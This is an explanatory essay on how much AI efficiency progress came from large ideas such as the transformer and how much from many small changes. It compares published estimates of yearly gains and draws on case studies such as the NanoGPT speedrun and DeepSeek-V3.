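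Mixture of experts is much older, and *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites a 1991 paper on it by Robert Jacobs, Geoffrey Hinton and others. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes a version with up to thousands of small networks, the experts, and a gating network that selects a handful of them for each input. A model can then have far more parameters without a matching increase in computation. The method probably had little value in 1991, when computers could not hold models large enough to need it. Even in 2017, the smaller transformer beat a mixture-of-experts system on the English–German test with about a sixth of the compute, though developers later combined the two.

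The Chinchilla rebalancing corrected a recommendation by Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised developers with ten times the compute to make a model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues cite later studies that traced the mistake to the use of small models, an incomplete count of parameters and a badly chosen warm-up period, during which training steps gradually grow larger.

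Adam and rotary position encodings refined earlier methods. Adam adapts the step size separately for each parameter, as the earlier optimizer RMSProp already did. Rotary encodings give a transformer the position of each word, because attention by itself ignores word order. Vaswani and colleagues had used sine and cosine waves for this, and pointed out that moving a fixed number of positions along the text is then a linear operation. That operation is a rotation, and rotary encodings, introduced in 2021, apply rotations directly within the attention step.

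Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also has a long history. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and receives a score for the results. AlphaGo Zero learned this way from games whose winner a computer could determine without human help. The newer step was to apply the method to language models that write out their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems.

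The table compares the six. The last column is guesswork, since nobody can rerun history without the discoverers.

| Idea | New? | Gain at first | Grows with compute? | Later work built on it | Others soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Mostly a new combination | Moderate, in translation | Apparently, by a lot | Nearly all large language models | Probably within a few years |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | No, a correction | Negligible at the scale of the 2020 experiments | Yes | Little | Very likely |
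| Mixture of experts | Yes, in 1991 | Unclear; up to about 2x in modern models | Disputed | Better ways to divide and select experts | Unclear |
| Adam | Partly | Small for recurrent language models | No sign of it in small models | Most transformer training | Probably |
| Rotary encodings | Partly | About 1.1x to 1.7x | Probably not | Methods for handling longer texts | Probably |
| RLVR | Mostly a new application | Large on checkable tasks | Unsettled | Reasoning models | Probably |

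Chinchilla rebalancing was a large improvement but not a deep insight, since it would rank low on most of these questions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its gain at 3.7x for 2023 budgets, more than the 2.6x for all the smaller changes they included. A researcher could have found it by repeating an old experiment with bigger models, so it would not have given anyone a long lead.

Mixture of experts is harder to classify, partly because researchers disagree about how its gain changes with scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that its advantage over ordinary models grows with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which extra experts mainly shift the scaling-law line without making it steeper. Whether mixture of experts counts as progress made since 2012 also depends on whether a historian credits the 1991 paper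 or the versions that worked in large models.

An idea can become more valuable because someone else changes the system around it. The Adam optimizer's value, for example, depended on the later arrival of transformers. Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best recurrent language models used other optimizers, but in their own small transformers, Adam gave a 1.67x gain over a simpler method.

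It is especially hard to tell how quickly rivals would have discovered reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on their own. They released reasoning models within months of the first one, but they already knew that the approach could work, so their speed is only weak evidence that they would have found it as quickly without that knowledge.

### Is the transformer one insight?

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the transformer's architecture from the techniques that came with it. They rebuilt Google's recurrent translation network with multi-head attention, layer normalization and other recent techniques, and rearranged its layers. The older network's published score on the English–German test was 24.67. The rebuilt one scored 28.49, slightly above the larger transformer's 27.94, and also scored slightly higher on English–French.

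At this scale, the old architecture could do as well as the transformer if it used the same techniques. It took more processor time to train, at 1,280 processor-hours for English–German against 768 for the transformer. Some of the techniques, such as multi-head attention, also came from the transformer paper itself. Both networks had fewer than 400 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about which design benefits more from today's much larger computing budgets.

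One could count a technique as a separate innovation if it also works elsewhere. By that rule, multi-head attention is separate from the removal of recurrence, because it improved both the transformer and a recurrent network. However, training broke down in both networks when Chen and colleagues removed layer normalization, and in the transformer when they stopped making all the processors update the model together. If each essential part gets credit for everything lost without it, the shares add up to far more than 100%.

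Publication habits cause a similar problem. Suppose a team finds a method with a 100x gain, while others find thirty unrelated improvements the size of SwiGLU, together worth about 111x. On a logarithmic scale, the team's method supplies about half of the total, and the three largest innovations supply 53%. If the team instead published the same work as ten papers, each adding one part and a gain of about 1.6x, the three largest innovations would supply only 15%, and progress would look much less lumpy even though the technology is the same.

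The choice of units affects real estimates too. Gundlach and colleagues got their 352x estimate for the transformer by comparing it with a plain, one-layer recurrent network of a kind available in 2012, so the estimate also includes the gains from attention, residual connections and layer normalization, which researchers had added to recurrent networks before 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that these three additions and the removal of recurrence contributed equally. The 72% share that Gundlach and colleagues give the transformer would then become four shares of 18%.

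*Lumpiness*, a wiki entry about Hanson's use of the word, notes that it is unclear how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy. A testable claim needs a unit and a threshold, for example that the three papers with the largest gains account for more than half of the total gain on a log scale.

If the question is whether one developer could suddenly pull ahead, the right unit is whatever a single team can add to public knowledge before its rivals do. The comparison should then start from the best systems of 2017, not a 2012 design. In translation that year, the smaller transformer's gain over a single ConvS2S network was at least about 2.9x on English–German, and the larger transformer's was at least about 6.5x on English–French. The true gains may have been higher, since both transformers also translated better. Even against the 2012 design, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain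 of only about 77x at 2017 levels of compute. A team that had kept the transformer secret would therefore have started with a lead smaller than 352x, although the lead could have grown with its compute.

### Ideas, gains and capability

A single deep insight can produce steady gains instead of one sudden jump. If an idea's advantage grows with compute, and developers increase their compute steadily, that idea can raise efficiency every year. A graph of efficiency would then rise smoothly even though most of the rise came from one idea.

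Capability can also jump when the ideas and gains are small. *Lumpiness* describes a case in which most improvements make little visible difference until one completes a set, like a missing gear. A milder version occurs when a task has twenty steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such tasks. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Steady progress on single steps would look like a sudden leap to a customer who only sees whether the job got done.

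Some useful innovations hardly affect training compute. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models, for which memory was not a serious problem, and its benefits were not obvious. It became important in much larger models, including PaLM. But its compute-equivalent gain in training is about 1x, so it would not appear in a list ranked by that measure.

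Commercial decisions also affect what the public sees. A developer may hold back small improvements for a year and release them in one product, or use a large gain to lower prices instead of improving answers. How suddenly released products improve is therefore weak evidence about whether a sudden idea was behind the improvement.

### Giving credit afterwards

According to a footnote in the transformer paper, Uszkoreit proposed the central idea, Niki Parmar built and tested "countless model variants", and two other authors replaced the team's software, which greatly improved the results and sped up the research. Later accounts tend to omit such details and give all the credit to one famous paper.

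*Attention Is All You Need* put normalization after each main operation. By 2018 the public code put it first, and Chen and colleagues found the order of operations very important to performance. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.87x gain from moving normalization before each operation, more than they measured for either SwiGLU or rotary encodings. Yet people who credit the original paper with the success of today's models usually include the benefit of this later change.

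An idea's fame also affects how much work researchers put into it. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale up recurrent networks, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale transformers. They acknowledge that more extensive tuning might improve the recurrent results. Part of the transformer's measured advantage could therefore come from the work researchers did on it after they had chosen it.

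## How fast have AI methods improved, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Dividing credit for progress between large and small ideas requires an estimate of total progress, and these estimates vary enormously. For language models, the central estimates range from about 3x to 20x a year. Over four years, 3x a year compounds to 81x and 20x a year to 160,000x. Researchers get these figures in two ways. Some track how the least compute needed to reach a fixed score changes over time. Others fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date, using results from many models.

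### The least compute for a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown based their 44x estimate on the training compute each later network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test images. GoogLeNet, from 2014, reached that score with 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. MobileNet raised the saving to 11x, two versions of ShuffleNet to 21x and 25x, and EfficientNet, in 2019, to 44x. The compute required halved about every 16 months, which is a gain of 1.7x a year.

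The steps varied widely in size. On a logarithmic scale, GoogLeNet supplied 39% of the total improvement and the second ShuffleNet less than 5%. But each network combined several ideas, and Hernandez and Brown could not say how much each idea contributed. When they removed one idea, batch normalization, from a ShuffleNet, the network did not learn at all.

Details of the experiment can also change the estimate as much as a good innovation does. At first, many networks matched AlexNet's accuracy on their 31st pass through the data, just after a scheduled cut in the size of the training adjustments. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four but made no meaningful difference to final accuracy.

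They nevertheless thought that 44x was probably too low, because the count starts only when somebody first reaches the score. Older methods would have needed much more compute than AlexNet to do as well, and the 44x leaves out that saving. They guessed that DQN, an earlier game-playing program, could have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. This omission matters for the dispute about large steps because, if a deep insight is what first makes a score possible, a measurement that begins at that score leaves out the insight and counts only the later improvements.

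The estimated rate of progress also depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 5.4 months at 84% and about 20 days at 88%. Early networks can reach a low target with moderately more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. But they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a very high target, which makes better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

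### Fitting performance to compute and date

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a formula to published results at many levels of accuracy. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for image classification every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. As *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains, such a fit in effect averages over different scores. But it needs a lot of data and depends on a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

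Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for language. They used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their losses on passages from Wikipedia and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. In simplified notation, their formula is

L = A / (N · e^(g·t))^α + B / (D · e^(h·t))^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The numbers g and h give the yearly growth in how efficiently models use parameters and data. A model with the same N and D but a later date thus behaves as if it were larger and had more data.

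The estimates for the data term show how the yearly rate is calculated. The exponent β was 0.040, and with the amount of data held constant, the logarithm of the term fell by 0.036 a year. Dividing 0.036 by 0.040 gives h = 0.9, so a year of progress was equivalent to having e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as much data. The gain for parameters was only 1.06x a year. Compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so the two gains multiply to about 2.6x a year. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many resampled versions of their dataset and got a median halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The split of the gain between parameters and data is much less certain than the total.

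Ho and colleagues extended the trend across 2014 to 2023 and estimated a gain of about 22,000x, or roughly 3x a year. They called this a naive extrapolation, and they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000x anywhere in their data. Over the same period, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold, so added compute contributed more than better methods did.

### What compute does not explain

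Both ways of estimating the total take the observed improvement, subtract what extra compute can explain, and attribute the remainder to better methods. Neither identifies individual innovations and measures their effects. With a fixed score, the remainder is the drop in compute needed to reach that score between an old model and a new one, whatever caused it. With a fitted formula, it is the improvement associated with a later date after controlling for parameters and tokens.

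The remainder therefore includes anything else that changed over the years, such as the quality of the training data. Ho and colleagues note that later models could also use more of the preceding text when predicting the next token. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from this change was 10% to 60% of the reduction from all algorithmic progress. Longer context can reasonably be counted as a better method, but the remainder is not just a series of discoveries about architecture.

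A fitted formula also has to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better research, and both increased over the same years. If every model from 2016 had used one amount of compute and every model from 2020 a hundred times as much, no statistical technique could separate the two effects. The real data are less extreme because developers trained both large and small models each year, but Ho and colleagues still list this correlation among their main limitations.

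### Newer and higher estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho also co-wrote, addresses part of this problem. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability number per model. To measure how much compute alone adds, Ho and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Each generation used a single training recipe, so differences in method could not distort the comparison. They then estimated how much the most capable models had improved beyond what their extra compute would predict. The central estimate was 6x a year.

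Only four models were available in each generation. The first two generations implied rates of 5x and 4x a year, while the third, LLaMA 3.1, implied 20x. Capability rose less with compute in LLaMA 3.1, so more of the general improvement was attributed to better methods. Ho and his co-authors found this result suspicious but had no strong reason to drop it. With the uncertainty within each generation included, the possible rates ranged from 1x to 50x a year.

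In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute again used fixed scores to estimate catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some developer has reached it. According to Epoch AI, his median estimate was 16x a year, and his overall guess was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. A developer that is catching up can learn from an existing system, including by training on its answers. The same techniques would not necessarily let the leading developer reach a new level of capability with so little compute.

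In 2026, Ho reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess, counting post-training compute as well, was that methods improve 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He said this guess could easily change. At 10x a year, methods would have improved nearly a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Ho found this hard to believe because the two models' designs are not very different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from a few changes that save more as compute grows.

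The table converts the estimates to yearly gains. The ranges for Scher and for Ho's review are 80% intervals, and the others are based on 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Subject | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification | Fixed score | 1.7x | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | Fitted formula | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, by loss | Fitted formula | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
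| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models, by test scores | Fitted formula | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models | Fixed score | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training of language models | Judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The newer figures are higher, but this is poor evidence that progress has sped up. The 2024 estimate covers pretraining and is based on prediction error, whereas the later ones are based on test scores and include some gains from post-training. Developers can also prepare models for well-known tests, which raises scores more than usefulness. Ho thinks progress may have sped up but is unsure.

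### Whitfill's objection

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) criticised the 2024 formula for assuming that the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if all developers were equally good in any given year. If better developers also train on more data, the fit attributes their models' whole lead to data, although part of it comes from better methods. It then overestimates the effect of data and underestimates progress in methods. If better developers use less data, perhaps because they can get ahead without it, the fit overestimates progress.

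The error can be large. Whitfill simulated a world in which methods improved by 45% a year. The fitted estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between a developer's quality and its amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

He also found a hint that the 2024 estimate was too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues had estimated 0.04. They divide by this exponent to get their growth rate, so the larger value would cut the rate to about a ninth. Because the rate is the logarithm of the yearly gain, a gain of 3x a year would fall to 1.13x, and the 22,000x gain over nine years would shrink to about 3x.

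Whitfill called this "very much a first-pass argument", and a correction of that size is hard to reconcile with more direct evidence. It would mean the compute requirement halves about every six years. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched three well-known ones and found that the requirement had halved every 6 to 15 months. Hernandez and Brown, who trained the networks themselves instead of relying on developers' choices, found that it halved every 16 months for images. Ho and colleagues had another explanation for their low exponent. About 80% of their models with known compute fell in a range where scaling laws with low and high exponents look much alike.

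In his 2026 review, Ho conceded that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that methods improve several-fold each year, partly because different approaches all allow for rapid progress. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because nearly all the estimates for language models rely on whichever models developers chose to train, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate of that kind. However, Whitfill and two co-authors themselves estimated an improvement of 3x a year, with an interval of 2x to 40x.

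Comparing models at a fixed score does not remove the problem that some developers have better methods than others. In an extreme example from Ho, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating this fivefold saving as a month of progress implies a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. But the saving could simply mean that OpenAI already had better methods than xAI.

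This objection applies less to another of Ho's examples, because both models came from OpenAI. GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ho converted the difference into a gain of 2x to 5x a year. This is only one comparison, and the gain includes the benefit of better data, but it is stronger evidence for a several-fold yearly gain than the much higher catch-up figures are for 20x.

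### Two histories with the same total

Even a precise estimate of total progress would leave the sizes of the individual innovations unknown. If a field's methods improve 3x a year for four years, they improve 81x altogether. Researchers could have achieved this with 44 small changes, eleven each year, each with a gain of about 1.105x. They could also have achieved it with one change that took four years to reach its full gain of 27x, along with small changes that together gave a 3x improvement.

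| End of year | Total from 44 small changes | Large change so far | Other small changes | Total in the second history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.3x | 1.3x | 3x |
| 2 | 9x | 5.2x | 1.7x | 9x |
| 3 | 27x | 11.8x | 2.3x | 27x |
| 4 | 81x | 27x | 3x | 81x |

Both histories have the same yearly totals, but the largest change accounts for about 2% of the gain in the first and 75% in the second, measured on a logarithmic scale. The gain from the large change could arrive gradually because it grows with compute, because some developers adopt the change years after others, or because researchers need time to learn how to use it well.

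A developer that missed one change would lose little efficiency in the first history but could end up 27 times less efficient in the second. If researchers kept finding small changes at the same pace, the first field would keep improving 3x a year, while the second would slow to about 1.3x a year once the large change had taken full effect, unless researchers found another large one.

The fitted formulas cannot show whether progress came steadily or in a few jumps, because they assume smooth growth. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against concluding from their results that the pace was constant. They chose a constant rate because they had too little data to estimate a separate rate for each year. Their model would have produced a smooth curve even if all the progress had come in one week.

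Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, trying one year at a time. Progress was markedly faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but the difference was usually small for the other dates. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, and noted that they could easily have missed a weaker one with their data. The test would not detect a large change that builds up at a constant rate, like the one in the table.

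To measure how much a particular change contributed, researchers have to train models with and without it and compare the compute they need. Ho and colleagues recommend such experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran some, and they attribute most of the gain to two changes and conclude that progress was "more punctuated" than smooth trends would suggest.

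## How much do many small changes add up to?

A language model from 2023 is still a transformer, but nearly every part of it differs slightly from the 2017 original. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, swapped one part at a time for an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The table gives the results as compute-equivalent gains.

| Part | Change | Gain |
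|---|---|---|
| Placement of normalization | From after each main operation to before it | 1.87x |
| Optimizer | From SGD to AdamW | 1.67x |
| Position encoding | From sine and cosine waves to rotary | 1.44x |
| Activation function | From GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Type of normalization | From LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules compared | Under 1.05x |

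The 2017 design put normalization after each main operation, where it rescales both the operation's result and the copy of the input that residual connections carry forward. Normalizing before the operation instead leaves that copy unchanged, which makes deep networks easier to train. RMSNorm is a simpler version of normalization that doesn't subtract the average. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses the same step size for all parameters, unlike Adam and its variant AdamW. The learning-rate schedule sets the size of the steps at each stage of training. Parameters usually start as small random numbers, but some developers start those in the last step of each layer at zero, so that the layer at first passes its input on unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues did not compare initializations.

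No single change gave a gain as large as 2x. The models had only 3.6 million parameters, and the comparison used a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5%, so these models were very weak. But in a further experiment with models of up to 29 million parameters, the combined gain from the newer parts hardly changed as compute increased.

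### Why the gains overlap

For that experiment, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer", which reverts the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule all at once. If the individual gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33x. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. The individual gains, including the one from switching architecture, multiply to 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

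The 7.9x gain is the product of about 6x from the switch from the LSTM and 1.33x from the four small changes. The small changes therefore account for 14% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Even that 14% depends on how one measures. The 1.33x and 7.9x come from lines fitted to many training runs. Gundlach and colleagues mention in a footnote that individual training curves give 2.7x for the four changes and 5.9x over the LSTM, which would raise the small changes' share to 56% and leave much less overlap to explain. The fitted lines use more of the data, but the twofold difference between the two estimates for the four changes is larger than any single gain in the table.

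The choice matters less at 2023 budgets, where Gundlach and colleagues credit small changes with 2.6x. That is roughly 1.33x multiplied by the 2x gain from mixture of experts that they took from other studies. Replacing 1.33x with 2.7x would raise the small changes' share of the total from 12% to about 19%. Untested innovations could raise it further. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated, and list a long tail of other innovations among the possible reasons. If small changes accounted for the whole gap, their share would be 28%.

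The results are consistent with changes that depend on each other. Suppose that two changes halve the compute requirement, but only when used together. Removing either one doubles the requirement, so each appears to be worth 2x and the two together 4x, when the real gain is 2x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because nothing else in it suits the engine. Changes that solve the same problem would have produced the opposite result. If either one is enough to solve it, removing one from a modern recipe does little harm, so single removals understate what both contribute.

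*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) tested changes to the training of models that make predictions from tables of data, both by adding changes individually and by removing them from the finished recipe. A tenfold increase in the learning rate alone cut training time by 42%, a 1.7x speedup. Removing it from the finished recipe raised training time by 223%, which implies a 3.2x speedup. A change in number format alone cut the time by 17%, but the finished recipe ran 6% faster without it, probably because another change had made it redundant. The gain from a small change therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, so comparing whole recipes is more reliable than adding up the gains from individual changes.

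Josephson and his co-workers made such a comparison with a model of 165 million parameters. Layer normalization, rotary encodings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5x. This figure is not strictly comparable with Gundlach and colleagues', because FlashAttention moves less data in and out of the processor's memory but does not reduce the number of operations. Josephson guesses that innovations that need a lot of compute to be effective, mainly the transformer, supplied perhaps 99% of the historical gain. But he puts the transformer's gain at 10x to 50x, which would make the small changes 24% to 35% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, well above the 1% left over from his guess.

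### Earlier attempts to add up small changes

Researchers had tried before to measure the combined effect of many small changes. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, rebuilt the network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had used in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He then added later techniques, such as a better optimizer, a different activation function and slightly shifted copies of the training images. These changes cut the error rate by about 60% without using new data or slowing the network down.

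*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) retrained ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, with a new training recipe and the same architecture. The model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from about 76% to 80.4%. But the new recipe used 600 passes through the data, several times more than older recipes usually did, so some of the improvement came from extra compute.

Narang and colleagues (2021) got a more discouraging result in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They tried many published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase, and most made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mostly either minor or developed in that codebase. This is compatible with the other two results, because Karpathy and the ResNet team could keep whatever worked. But it means nobody can estimate the total gain by counting papers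 that claim an improvement.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since 2024, a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun has produced a much better record of how small changes accumulate. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can. They all use eight H100 processors and the same stream of web text, but can change almost anything else. Karpathy's version, the starting point, took 45 minutes in May 2024. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reported that by March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds in June, which would make the speedup 35-fold.

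A copy of the competition's log, Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, gives the times of the first 23 records. These were the largest steps:

| Record | Main changes | Minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New activation function, zero initialization and two others | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47x |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encodings | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43x |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a software tool for efficient attention | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43x |
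| 9 | Extra connections between layers and two others | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32x |
| 3 | The Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26x |

The top three records supplied 32% of the 31-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, even though two of them combined several changes. None of the 54 records after the 23rd is likely to displace them, because those 54 together gave only about 2.1x, or 1.4% each on average. The gains were much less concentrated in a few changes than in Gundlach and colleagues' account of 2012 to 2023, in which the transformer alone supplied 72%. But the competition started with a transformer and never increased the scale. Like Hollander's rayon plants, it shows how much small changes can achieve within one technology, but not how they compare with inventing the technology.

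Muon is the best candidate for a deep insight in the speedrun. When an optimizer adjusts a grid of parameters, most of the adjustment often goes in a few directions. Muon spreads the adjustment more evenly across all directions. In this competition, it needed about a third less training text than Adam, with less than 2% extra time per run. Introducing it produced 7% of the total gain, or 10% with the improvements that followed a week later. METR classes Muon as a breakthrough because the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger Chinese models, later adopted it.

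METR also rated how non-obvious each record was, with help from an AI coding assistant. Records rated shallow or moderate accounted for about 21x of the 31x gain, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. However, METR rated what the contestant did, not the original idea. Record 12 counts as shallow because the contestant essentially switched to a new library, although the library was sophisticated. Techniques taken directly from papers or software contributed 6.7x, more than half of the gain on the same scale, which means that much of the speedrun was catching up with work done elsewhere. Ideas that originated in the competition contributed 1.6x.

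The later steps were small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by a contestant who does not work in AI, lists sixteen changes from 2025 that each saved between half a second and four seconds on a run of just under three minutes. One of them, changing the number of certain parameters from 64 to 56 or 72, saved about a second and a half, and the contestants do not fully understand why.

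Some of the gains carry over to larger models. In October 2024, when the small model was training 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as at the start, the same recipe produced a model with 1.5 billion parameters for $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. This comparison used a test of common-sense reasoning instead of loss. The organisers concede that some tricks are unlikely to work at scale, such as logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's raw scores for possible next tokens can become.

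Gundlach analysed the competition in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*. The gain averages about 1.6x a year over the seven years since GPT-2, with the data held fixed, which is well below Ho and colleagues' estimate for the whole field. He found that nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations. Faster software added only about 1.1x, perhaps because the starting version was already well optimised. At about 1.6x a year, methods would have improved 6.8x between 2019 and 2023, but his team's experiments predict only 2.9x. He suspects that some speedrun gains do not scale, and also that the experiments missed some innovations. If they did miss some, the paper understates how much small changes contribute.

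The savings look much larger outside the competition, because they include cheaper hardware and better data. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that the cost of matching GPT-2 on a set of tests fell 600-fold in seven years, from about $43,000 to $73. He took many of the recent improvements from the speedrun.

### DeepSeek-V3, part by part

Contestants care only about reaching a target loss quickly, but the developer of a large commercial model has other concerns too. Many parts of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, address those concerns, and DeepSeek described the recipe in unusual detail. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

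| Purpose | Parts of the recipe | In a count of training operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictions for the same compute | Mixture of experts, SwiGLU, rotary encodings, predicting an extra token ahead | Yes |
| Faster operations | 8-bit arithmetic, calculating and communicating at the same time | No |
| Steady training | RMSNorm before each operation, a gradual warm-up, a new way of balancing the experts | Partly |
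| Affordable long texts | Multi-head latent attention, a method for extending the context after most of the training | Hardly |

Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 lets a processor do roughly twice as many operations per second, but the rounding errors can ruin training. DeepSeek therefore kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. It also had to balance the load across experts, because if the model sends most tokens to a few of them, the others learn little and the processors that hold them sit idle. Earlier recipes added a penalty for imbalance to the loss, which interferes with learning to predict text. DeepSeek mainly adjusts each expert's chance of selection according to how many tokens it receives.

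Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a transformer needs to generate text. The transformer stores a list of numbers for every earlier token, which attention uses to produce the next one. With DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and 128 attention heads, the ordinary method would need about 4 megabytes per token, or around 500 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. Six of DeepSeek's processors combined could not hold that much. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of these numbers, which takes about 9 gigabytes for the same text.

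Josephson reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million processor-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest LLaMA 3.1 model. The mixture of experts alone could explain this elevenfold difference, because LLaMA 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. The other changes, along with differences in data, help to explain why DeepSeek-V3 still performed well with so much less compute.

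### Gains that the measure leaves out

Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD needed only 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW in a small model, but they also found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD and more than 128 passages per step. Large developers need far more passages than that because they divide each step among thousands of processors, so SGD is a much worse choice for them than a count of operations suggests.

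Instability also wastes compute in a way that small experiments do not reveal. If a large training run has an even chance of collapsing just before the end, and the developer must then start again, finishing takes two attempts on average. A change that prevents the collapse would therefore halve the expected compute, but it would show no gain in small runs that never collapse.

A change that saves compute in small models can even make training unstable in larger ones. When the developers of Kimi K2 scaled up Muon, some of the numbers inside the attention step grew out of control. They added a limit on those numbers and then completed the main training run without a sudden rise in loss. Measured by compute-equivalent gain, the limit would count for almost nothing next to Muon, although the developers needed both.

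Gundlach also points out that much of the software for spreading a model across many processors or reducing its memory use makes larger models possible instead of reducing the compute that existing ones need. In the extreme case, no amount of compute would let the older method match the new performance, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

This doesn't mean that small changes account for most of the progress. A stable network can take larger steps and learn faster, so the measured gains already include part of the benefit of stability. Developers can often deal with instability in another way, such as taking smaller steps or restarting from a saved copy, so a change that prevents it is worth at most the extra time and computation the alternative would take. When a run depends on several essential parts, the whole result can't be credited to each of them.

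The omission weakens the case for crediting the transformer with 72% of the gain. That figure includes everything the architecture gains from the much larger compute budgets of 2023. Developers could use that much compute on one model only because other researchers had worked out how to keep training stable and run thousands of processors without leaving them idle.

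## How much of the gain came from the transformer, and why did it grow with compute?

In the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8. At 2023 compute budgets, they credit the transformer alone with a gain of 352x. The gain grows with compute because the transformer's scaling law has a steeper slope than the LSTM's, not because of any further ideas.

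### When the lines are not parallel

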